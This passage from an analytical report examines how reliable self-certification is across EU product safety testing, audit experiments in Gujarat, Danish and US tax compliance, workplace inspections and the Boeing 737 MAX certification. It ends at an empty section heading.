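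A toy sold without a CE mark breaks the law, but its maker has not used the mark to declare it compliant. Such toys show that some sellers ignore the system. To measure how often declarations are false, researchers would have to exclude unmarked toys and test those whose makers declared them compliant.

The numbers from the cheap-electronics test make it possible to do something close to this. The laboratory failed 86 devices, 41 had faulty markings or contact details, and 91 failed on at least one of the two counts. It follows that 36 devices failed on both, 50 failed only in the laboratory and just five failed only on their markings:

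| | Over a chemical limit | Within the limits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty markings | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| Correct markings | 50 | 82 | 132 |
| Total | 86 | 87 | 173 |

Faulty markings were a useful warning sign, since 88% of the devices that had them also broke the chemical limits. But 38% of the correctly marked devices broke the limits too, so even with a proper CE mark, the declaration on a 10-euro gadget was often false.

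A false declaration may not put the buyer in much danger. Lead sealed inside a torch is mainly a problem for whoever recycles it, and a toy car that interferes with other devices will not normally hurt the child who plays with it. These products still breach requirements the maker signed for, and the maker could have found most such breaches by paying for a laboratory test. The breaches count fully against the accuracy of declarations, but they don't show how many products cause injuries.

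The TIC Council's figures need a similar adjustment. Its laboratory left out clauses of the standards unrelated to safety, so its 71% failure rate is less inflated by paperwork failures than most of the others, although it does count missing warnings. But harmonised standards are voluntary, so some of the 57 products with non-dangerous failures may have met the legal requirement some other way. That is much less likely for the 28 dangerous products, because a product that could start a fire in normal use can hardly meet the legal requirement.

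### From the sample to the whole market

Nearly all these programmes targeted products that the testers expected to fail, so their results are a bad guide to the market as a whole.

Suppose that inspectors sample only the riskiest tenth of products, where 55% fail, and that 10% of all other products fail. The failure rate for the whole market is then

0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 10% = 14.5%.

In this example, inspectors test a tenth of the products on a market, and 55% of those fail. If 10% of the other products would also fail, the failure rate for the whole market is 14.5%, and a newspaper reader who took 55% as the market rate would overestimate it nearly fourfold. If only 2% of the others would fail, the market rate is 7.3%, and if 40% would, it is 41.5%. The inspectors would correctly report 55% in all three cases, because they tested none of the other products.

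Testing more products from the same tenth would not help, because a targeted sample of 20,000 measures the targeted products very precisely but provides no information about the rest. A random sample of about 530 products from the whole market would be enough to estimate a failure rate of 14.5% to within three percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Buying 500 random products a year would cost far less than the officials' time spent on the customs actions, but it would also take fewer dangerous products off the market, which is why authorities prefer targeting.

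French figures show how much targeting can change a failure rate. In a foreword to the DGCCRF's *Rapport d'activité 2025*, the economy minister writes that the share of online products found dangerous rose from 25% in 2023 to 45% in 2025. He presents the increase as a success for his inspectors and attributes it to targeting the most sensitive goods, such as childcare articles, toys and electrical items. Without that explanation, the percentages could be misread as showing that online goods had become almost twice as dangerous in two years.

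The DGCCRF's inspections of businesses followed the same pattern. The number of establishments and websites it checked fell from 67,239 in 2023 to 57,835 in 2025, while the share that required corrective or punitive action rose from 21.1% to 25.8%. The DGCCRF again attributes the increase to better targeting.

Failure rates for chemicals vary even more. BEUC (2025), a federation of European consumer organisations, cites a 2020 enforcement project in which 78% of the products that inspectors checked on marketplaces and web shops broke REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. In a 2022 project coordinated by the European Chemicals Agency, 18% of about 2,400 products did not comply. The gap is more likely due to differences in the products, sellers and rules covered than to makers improving that much in two years, so neither figure is useful as a general rate for chemicals in consumer goods.

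Alert counts are even harder to interpret because they don't show how many products were checked. Authorities issued 4,671 Safety Gate alerts about dangerous products in 2025, which Ashton reports was more than double the number in 2022. BEUC's *EU must step up its efforts* cautions that this could mean products became less safe, countries checked more of them, or the checks became more efficient.

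Even a random sample of products would not quite measure the risk to buyers, because testers count each model once, however many units it sells. If five of ten kettle models are unsafe, the failure rate is 50%. But if the five safe models make up 95% of sales, only one in twenty kettles sold is unsafe. The failure rate can also understate the risk, as when a cheap and dangerous product becomes a bestseller. None of the programmes above weighted its results by sales.

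### Established makers and anonymous sellers

Deterrence theory predicts that declarations will be least reliable where sellers are hard to trace and do not expect to deal with the regulator again. The electronics test gives this some support. Shops and websites sold broadly similar cheap devices under the same law and with the same right to self-certify, but the devices sold online failed about twice as often. The DGCCRF had also found that products from marketplaces were dangerous more often than those from other channels.

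This may be because a shop has an address and something to lose, and an importer or wholesaler has often looked at its goods before they go on sale. The two groups of devices may also have differed in other ways, such as price, and the authorities did not choose either group at random. Still, the gap of 35 percentage points is large enough to suggest that the rate of false declarations depends heavily on who is declaring and who is selling.

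The problem extends beyond parcels from abroad. More than a third of the devices that authorities bought in shops broke the chemical limits. According to Ashton, 1,648 of the Safety Gate alerts in 2025, or 35%, concerned products from within the European Economic Area. The TIC Council's 71% failure rate also came from products sold in ordinary shops. Its sample included well-known brands, so it could have compared them with unknown ones, but neither Nemko nor BMTA gives separate rates for the two.

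Sometimes nobody can tell who made the declaration. In two EU-wide "sweeps", officials looked into this by checking whether online listings carried the information that the law requires. The results often appear alongside the safety figures, although the officials only read web pages and tested no products.

The first sweep ran from 1 April to 15 May 2025 and, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes results of its first product surveillance test* (2025), covered more than 1,700 items for young children. Ashton reports that 52% of listings gave the required manufacturer details and 68% gave those of a responsible person in the EU. On the largest platforms, the rates were 65% and 81%. Officials also found sixteen listings for products that authorities had already reported as dangerous. In six cases, a product reappeared after a large platform had removed it.

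The second sweep covered nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that 58% of listings identified all of the manufacturer, the responsible person and the product. The previous year's figure of 52% came from a less strict test that concerned only the manufacturer, and the products were partly different, so the two percentages do not show how much listings improved. The marketplaces themselves clearly improved, as the share that had registered with Safety Gate and named a contact for the authorities rose from 53% to 91%.

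On roughly two in five listings, an official who suspected a product in 2026 would have lacked some of the information needed to identify it or request its technical file. The law requires that file to be kept for ten years, but this helps little if officials don't know whom to ask for it.

### Whether certified products do better

People often cite the TIC Council's results as evidence that third-party assessment works better than self-certification. The Council's members sell third-party assessment, so they would gain from this conclusion. Using an outside laboratory made it harder for them to influence the measurements, but they could still influence which products to buy, which clauses to test and how to present the results.

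A bigger weakness is that the 2022 study tested no certified products. Suppose that 71% of self-declared appliances fail. If 65% of certified ones failed too, certification would be worth little, and the fault would probably lie with the standards or with factories that cannot build every unit to the approved design. If only 5% of certified ones failed, the case for certification would look strong. The study's results are consistent with both.

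Even a study that tested both self-declared and independently certified products could mislead if certification was optional. Manufacturers that pay for certification are likely to be careful already, or to supply a large retailer that requires proof of quality. Their products would probably have been safer than average without the certificate. Researchers therefore need to compare manufacturers that had no choice, for example by testing one type of product before and after the law begins to require certification by a notified body.

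The customs officials who checked protective equipment in late 2025 may already have some of the data. Manufacturers can certify their own sunglasses but not their own bicycle helmets, so separate failure rates for the two would give at least a rough comparison. However, the products differ in many other ways, and sellers of illegal goods may ignore both procedures. In March 2026, the Commission was still finishing a full report on the customs actions.

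Product testing so far supports the claim that many self-declared products fail, but it does not show how many of those failures an outside assessor would have prevented.

### How much authorities check

Whether a manufacturer cuts corners depends partly on how likely it is to be caught. Authorities check only about 100 products per million inhabitants a year, so that chance is small. Recorded checks have increased over the longer term, but some of the increase may come from better record-keeping. In its single market scoreboard, the European Commission warns that some countries probably under-reported investigations in the first years of compulsory data collection.

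Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs*, drawing on the Commission's latest annual figures, reports that customs officers inspected 65 of every million imported items in 2025, about a third of the 2022 rate. Officers carried out more inspections, 387,588 in 2025 against roughly 300,000 in 2022, but imports grew faster, from 1.5 billion items to almost 6 billion.

Officers found enough reason for concern to suspend 205,888 items, or 53% of those they inspected, and they finally refused 58,391, or 15%. The refusal rate is another possible "failure rate" for imports, but it is far below the 55% from the special action of spring 2025. It is lower because officials can release faulty goods if the seller is able to correct the faults.

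By a rough calculation, a dishonest seller would lose little to these inspections. Suppose it posts 1,000 unsafe phone chargers to EU customers in separate parcels, each worth 10 euros. If customs picked parcels at random at the 2025 rate, there would be about a 6% chance that officers opened any of them. If they refused every charger they found, the seller would expect to lose about 65 cents on the whole batch. Officers target risky parcels, so the real expected loss is higher. But even if they were a hundred times more likely to open these parcels than others, it would be 65 euros on goods worth 10,000 euros.

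The calculation leaves out fines, which could change the result if authorities imposed them often. After the cheap-electronics test, the most common measures were withdrawing the product and banning its sale. These protect later buyers but let the seller keep what it has already earned, so the penalty in the deterrence condition is little more than the value of the unsold stock.

France has been more aggressive. The DGCCRF reports that its administrative fines and criminal settlements totaled more than 200 million euros in 2025, and that over 2 million industrial products left the market after its tests. But most of the authority's work concerns other matters. The largest penalty its director mentions, 41 million euros against a fast-fashion platform, was for misleading sales practices and unjustified environmental claims.

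Putting pressure on platforms may work better than pursuing individual sellers, because a platform has assets, a reputation and years of future dealings with the regulator. The EU's Digital Services Act already allows such pressure. Investigations under the act can examine how very large platforms keep out non-compliant products and stop suspended traders from returning, according to a French government answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. But the act does not make marketplaces liable for each unsafe product that other traders sell through them.

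### The European Product Act

The Commission plans to change some of this through the European Product Act, a package meant to revise the rules on harmonised standards, the 2008 framework behind CE marking, and the 2019 regulation on market surveillance. A group of member states expected proposals in the third quarter of 2026, according to their note for a ministers' meeting that May (Council of the EU, 2026). One would combine the CE framework with market surveillance, and another would deal with standards.

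The standards proposal came first, according to the law firm MAAK Law. In September 2026, Euronews still described the market surveillance part as a draft. Parliament and the member states cannot adopt that part until the Commission formally proposes it, and they may then change it considerably.

The draft would make marketplaces liable, which goes further than the customs reform that EU institutions have been negotiating separately. Under that reform, Ashton explains, a marketplace could choose whether to take on an importer's duties, including those for product compliance, although the Commission's announcement in EU Reporter describes platforms and sellers as "deemed importers" responsible for customs obligations. A platform that mostly carries anonymous sellers would have little reason to take on an importer's duties.

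France has called for an EU-wide market surveillance authority, and the industry associations Orgalim and BusinessEurope support the idea as long as the new body does not take over the work of national authorities. Compliant manufacturers have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement because they lose sales to competitors that skip the tests. A central authority could also track sellers that move between countries, which is difficult for 27 national agencies that do not always cooperate well.

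The European Parliament wants digital product passports, electronic records attached to individual types of goods, to replace declarations of conformity, as the EU's new toy law already provides. An official could then read a toy's declaration at once instead of writing to a manufacturer that may not answer, which should make missing declarations easier to spot. It would do less to catch products like the 50 devices in the electronics test that had correct markings but too much lead, cadmium or plasticiser, because a manufacturer can enter a false statement in a database as easily as it can print one.

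Not everyone agrees that the law needs changing. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises EU institutions on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, reviewed the 2019 regulation in April 2026 and concluded that the problems came from weak enforcement rather than the rules. The Commission has scheduled an evaluation of the regulation for the last quarter of 2026, after the date it had set for proposing the replacement.

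## Experiments and statistical studies of self-reporting, inspection and auditing

Product tests show how many goods fail after their makers declare them compliant, but not what those makers would have done under different rules. The surest way to find out is to assign rules to firms at random. Regulators in India, Denmark and the United States have randomized some of their checks on polluters, taxpayers and employers.

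### Auditors hired by the plants they audit

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its most polluting plants since 1996, when its High Court concluded that government inspections were failing. An auditor visits each plant in three seasons a year, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

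The court tried to prevent abuse by requiring audit teams to have science or engineering degrees and to get a new certificate from the Board every two years. An audit firm can work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it can lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all said that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

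Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the Board. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
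- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at some of these plants so that the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under both systems.

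Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. If plants had been aiming for that range to save money on filters, the repeat readings would have clustered there too. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up figures that would pass without attracting attention.

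Across all pollutants, the false passes (readings that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit) came to 28.8% of readings under the old system. The new rules cut this by 23.4 percentage points, or about 80%. From these estimates one can calculate how far a reader could have trusted a pass:

| | Plant hires the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
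| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Share of reported passes that were true | 66% | 92% |
| Share of violations reported as passes | 65% | 14% |

The last two rows assume that auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit. Under the old system, a pass raised the chance that a reading was within the limit only from 56% to 66%, so the regulator learned little more from the audit than it could have guessed from the average plant. Under the new rules, about nine in ten readings that passed were really within the limit.

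The improvement came from the same auditors reporting differently, not from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For organic pollution in water, one standard deviation was about 200 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment, so a fall of 0.21 would be more than 40 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30.

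Yet the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which could cut their pollution a great deal and still be far over the limit. These plants were also the most likely to be punished if their pollution was reported honestly. The Board threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money on getting under it.

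The size of the estimated reduction in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings. The same plants had polluted heavily before, which suggests the high readings were genuine, but a repeat of the experiment elsewhere might well find a smaller effect.

The experiment also cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution as soon as bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little, since an unchecked auditor can take the extra money and keep inventing figures. Random assignment without repeat readings would have stopped plants from choosing lenient auditors, but it would not have caught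 lazy ones.

Two years may also be too short to see how people adapt. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. About 30% of plants submitted no audit in the first year, under either system, so better auditors could not have helped the regulator with those plants. The researchers estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and that the benefit of lower pollution was $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

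The Gujarat auditors were third parties by any usual definition. They were separate companies with qualified staff and a government certificate, and they had no plants of their own. In ISO/IEC's terms, they were independent but not impartial. An auditor that a firm chooses, pays and can replace may be independent only in name, and Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited firm did not hire the auditor. Gujarat's rules on qualifications and rotation had not changed this arrangement. Auditors became much more honest when the experiment stopped firms from choosing and paying them and added checks.

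### Income that only the taxpayer reports

A tax return is a form of self-certification. The taxpayer signs a statement of income, and the tax authority accepts most returns without examining them. For some income, the authority also receives a report from a third party, such as an employer or a bank. Third-party reporting differs from third-party assessment because the third party supplies a second record of the payment but does not examine the return.

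In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) used a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers to measure how third-party reporting affects tax evasion. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The working-paper version reports that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties reported, but on 37% of the income that no third party reported.

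Third parties reported 95% of all income in Denmark, so these rates imply that about 2% of income went untaxed overall. Nearly nine-tenths of that untaxed income came from the 5% that third parties did not report. The researchers attribute the low total more to third-party reporting, which makes cheating difficult, than to moral reluctance to cheat, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a digest by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

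The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) finds a similar pattern. The IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) divides income by how much the authority hears about it from others:

| What others report to the IRS | Examples | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything, and the employer withholds the tax | Wages | 1% |
| Nearly everything | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% |
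| Some | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Little or nothing | Sole traders, farms, rents | 55% |

These percentages are shares of income, and a few large omissions can outweigh many small ones. The 55% therefore does not mean that 55% of sole traders filed a false return. The figures are also net of income that people reported by mistake.

Much of the 55% comes from a statistical model, because IRS auditors cannot find everything. The agency learned this from a study of 1976 returns in which auditors worked without the reports from employers and banks. When the IRS later compared the results with those reports, it found that the auditors had missed $2.28 of unreported income for every dollar they caught. Trained auditors with legal powers to see the books had found only about 30% of the unreported income that employers and banks had already documented.

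The IRS now estimates what auditors miss by comparing them with one another. If one examiner regularly finds more unreported income than a colleague does on similar returns, the difference suggests how much the colleague overlooks. For 2014–2016, the agency estimates that people failed to report $278 billion a year in individual income tax, of which auditors found $145 billion. For income with little or no third-party reporting, they found $50 billion of $126 billion. If unreported income is proportional to unreported tax, counting only what auditors found would lower the misreporting rate for this income from 55% to about a third, which is close to the Danish rate and still far above the rate for wages.

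Neither country assigned third-party reporting at random. Sole traders and employees may differ in honesty, and a café owner has more chances than a nurse to make an innocent mistake, so the gap between 0.3% and 37% cannot all be attributed to third-party reporting. But the Danish researchers also sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers, and according to the NBER digest, announcing a high probability of audit brought in substantial revenue. Because random selection made recipients and non-recipients similar in character, many people must have been declaring less than they could have.

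It is still hard to say how much of the misreporting is deliberate. The US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that fraud causes losses of $116 billion to $304 billion a year. The range is this wide even though the IRS can demand taxpayers' records.

### Why random audits give better rates

Most tax audits, like most product checks, target suspicious cases. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) warns that such audits find a higher rate of non-compliance than exists among taxpayers in general.

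Random selection avoids this problem even if the authority audits some groups more heavily than others. Suppose it audits one in 100 sole traders and one in 1,000 employees. It can then estimate the total for everyone by counting each audited trader's result 100 times and each audited employee's result 1,000 times. The IRS audits about 14,000 random returns a year for this purpose and examines more items on each than in an ordinary audit.

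Random audits take up officials' time with honest people and can miss rare but very large violations. The IRS says, for example, that its small sample of people with incomes above $5 million may understate evasion in that group.

They are also slow. The latest US estimates, published in October 2024, put unpaid tax of all kinds at $696 billion for 2022. But they rest mainly on audits of returns for 2014–2016, and the IRS assumed that people's behaviour had not changed since. Its announcement that voluntary compliance had remained steady at about 85% largely reflects that assumption. Barry Johnson, who used to run the agency's data and research division, writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that an update was due in autumn 2025. It had not appeared when EconoTimes published *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* on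 17 November 2026, so nobody can yet tell how recent staff cuts at the IRS have affected compliance.

### What a visit from an inspector changes

Tax audits measure whether people tell the truth. Workplace inspections offer evidence about conduct, because researchers can count injuries afterwards.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the safety regulator had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections cost jobs or reduced sales.

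The same three researchers later studied a much larger federal programme, which sent inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. For many of these workplaces, a lottery decided which ones inspectors would visit in a given year. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that paid for the study, reports results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces the lottery selected had 3% fewer serious injuries over the year of the inspection and the next three years. If inspections had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures calls the result "highly suggestive" but not yet strong evidence.

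The true effect is probably somewhat larger than 3%. Inspectors never reached about a fifth of the workplaces the lottery selected, and they visited about a quarter of those it did not select within the following three years, which made the two groups more alike. For workplaces that inspectors visited, the estimated reduction is 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the government about $3,400, or $4,250 per serious injury avoided.

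The federal result deserves more weight than the Californian one because the sample was far larger and the researchers had registered their analysis in advance. The two studies also covered different workplaces and counted different injuries, so the federal estimate of 3% is compatible with the Californian estimate of 9%. Together they suggest that an occasional inspection makes workplaces a little safer at no visible cost to business. This gain is modest compared with the change in Gujarat, where auditors came three times a year and others checked their work.

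### Promises that nobody enforces

Firms sometimes promise to regulate themselves before any law requires it. The American chemical industry did so with Responsible Care, a programme its trade association launched in 1989 to repair the industry's public image. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance, but until 2002 no third party certified that they had done so, and the association did not penalise members that failed to improve.

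In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used the programme to test two predictions. Supporters of self-regulation expected peer pressure and shared norms to make members cleaner, while critics expected firms to join to improve their reputation and carry on as before. Members did not improve faster than firms outside the programme, which supported the critics' prediction. King and Lenox concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

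Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies three difficulties that self-regulation programmes face. In the chemical industry they would work roughly as follows. Dirty firms are keener to join than clean ones because they have more to gain from a good reputation (adverse selection). Once they join, they can skip the expensive improvements and still keep that reputation (moral hazard). If the programme does improve the industry's reputation, firms that never joined also benefit (free riding).

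Chemical companies chose whether to join the programme, and those with the worst problems may have been the most eager (adverse selection). Members' slow progress could therefore reflect the kind of firm that joined rather than a failure of the programme. This makes King and Lenox's study weaker evidence about cause and effect than the Gujarat experiment, though it does show that membership was a poor guide to how a company would perform.

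In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that more successful programmes draw on outside pressure, from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and evaluate members clearly and impartially, often through third parties. He adds that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care to improve.

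Other firms make their promises directly to a regulator. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used records of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to study which of these firms follow through. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep commitments made without an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because firms that commit under threat only want to remove the threat.

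Facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to keep their promises, so self-regulation works least well on the firms that most need to change. Short and Toffel conclude that it can usefully supplement ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it. The facilities in their study, like the chemical companies, chose whether to make a promise, so unmeasured differences between facilities may explain part of the result.

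### Which conditions for trust the studies test

Theory suggested eight conditions under which self-certification should work well. The studies bear on about half of them:

| Condition | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider can check the claim at reasonable cost | Danish and US tax audits; repeat readings in Gujarat | Strong support, though the tax comparison is not a randomised one |
| A false claim costs more than it saves | Danish audit letters; pollution cuts in Gujarat | Support: people responded to the chance of an audit, and plants where penalties were likely |
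| The regulator will use its sanctions | Short and Toffel; King and Lenox | Support, from firms that chose whether to take part |
| Those who check do not depend on those they check | Gujarat | Strong support for the whole package of reforms |

In all the studies, people report more accurately, or behave better, when someone who does not depend on them can find out the truth. Having a second record matters more than the professional standing of whoever holds it. For example, a bank that routinely reports interest payments does more to keep reporting honest than a certified auditor whom the audited plant can dismiss.

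The findings on threats are less consistent. Danish taxpayers declared more after a letter that threatened an audit, but American facilities kept their promises better if nobody had threatened them first. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid offers one way to reconcile these results. Firms may cooperate most willingly when they know that the regulator is watching and could punish them, but has not yet needed to threaten them. A tax authority that deals with millions of people it doesn't know cannot rely on that kind of relationship and may need to threaten audits explicitly.

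Several conditions remain almost untested. The Gujarat experiment did not test vague requirements or requirements that lack a reliable test, because every plant faced numerical limits and a standard way of measuring pollution. None of the studies varied how much the firm could afford to pay in fines, whether a manager was personally liable, or how much admitting a violation reduced the firm's penalty.

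The studies here also lack the most direct comparison, which would randomly split one group of firms between self-certification and third-party assessment. Duflo and colleagues compared a compromised outside check with a better one, and the compromised one missed about two-thirds of violations. A legislator who replaces self-certification with assessment by an auditor the firm chooses may therefore gain much less than "third-party assessment" suggests.

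## Four industry cases: aircraft, diesel cars, breast implants and US vehicle safety

Only a few companies make airliners or breast implants, so researchers can't run the kind of experiments that are possible when a regulator oversees hundreds of similar plants or thousands of taxpayers. Most of what is known about how certification fails in these industries comes from case histories. In three of the cases below, someone outside the company approved the product before it went on sale, but it still turned out to be unsafe or illegal. In the fourth, US vehicle safety, manufacturers certify their own products without prior approval, and the results have been fairly good.

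### Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner design, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Under a programme set up in 2005, some Boeing employees act as the FAA's "authorised representatives" and decide whether parts of a design meet federal rules, while Boeing continues to pay them. The FAA still issues the final certificate, so this is not pure self-certification, but it may rely largely on what the company tells it.

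According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before approving the 737 MAX, the agency had delegated 79 of 91. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report is based on Boeing's emails and on findings by other investigators.

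The FAA intended delegation for low-risk, well-understood designs, so that its engineers could concentrate on anything new or critical to safety. Boeing therefore had a reason to present new features as old ones. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. In 2013, a group of Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved the plan.

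MCAS relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An earlier version that Boeing built for a military tanker used at least two such sensors and could not activate repeatedly. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew of this result. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to. Another representative asked in 2015 whether a single failed sensor could set MCAS off, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

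In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did. The aviation news service AIN (2020) reports that, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing never submitted certification documents on the redesign. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not.

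The FAA could have examined MCAS more closely. It initially retained approval of two safety analyses that covered the system, then delegated both to Boeing in the last months before certification. The FAA had rejected one analysis because it needed corrections, and left Boeing to approve the corrected version. An international panel of aviation authorities later concluded that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special paper on it. The panel believed this paper would have revealed that the software could overpower the pilots' controls. The certification file contained 88 such papers, none about MCAS.

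Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about MCAS by name many times over several years and had described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed the system's existence but objected to how Boeing had presented it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had still seriously misunderstood MCAS. A company can follow every step of the process while the regulator remains unaware of the main danger.

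Nobody outside Boeing worked out the danger from the documents. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia caused MCAS to push the nose down more than twenty times, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

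There had been warnings about delegation in general. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing FAA engineers wrote that it went against human nature to assume a company with so much money at stake would always judge its own compliance correctly. Penalties were small. In 2015, Boeing paid $12 million to settle a series of FAA enforcement cases and agreed to pay another $24 million if it broke the agreement. The combined $36 million is less than 0.05% of the $80 billion in gross profit that Boeing made over roughly the period of the violations.

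#### Penalties and new rules

The crashes led to much larger penalties. In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay $2.5 billion and improve its compliance programme in exchange for a deferred prosecution. In 2024, the government said Boeing had broken this agreement.

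A judge rejected a second deal, in which Boeing would have pleaded guilty. Under a third deal in 2025, the government dropped the charge and Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion. This sum covers fines, compensation for families and safety improvements, according to Fortune (2025).

In *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas approved the dismissal because the law gave him little power to refuse, but he harshly criticized its terms. The government had earlier insisted that Boeing could not reform itself without an independent monitor, yet the agreement let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. The judge found that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe. The victims' families lost their appeal in the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise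 Connolly Ryan* (2026). *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (Chiem, 2026) reports that they then asked the full court to review the decision.

It is still uncertain who lied, if anyone did. A jury acquitted a Boeing technical pilot whose main defence was that he was a scapegoat for the company. The case seems to involve deliberate understatement, carelessness about the simulator result and an honest but wrong belief that pilots would cope.

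In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and let the FAA fine supervisors who interfere with authorised representatives. HSToday reports that the FAA itself judged whether the MAX's design changes complied before the aircraft returned to service in November 2020. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that, during this review, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

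#### Where delegation stands in 2026

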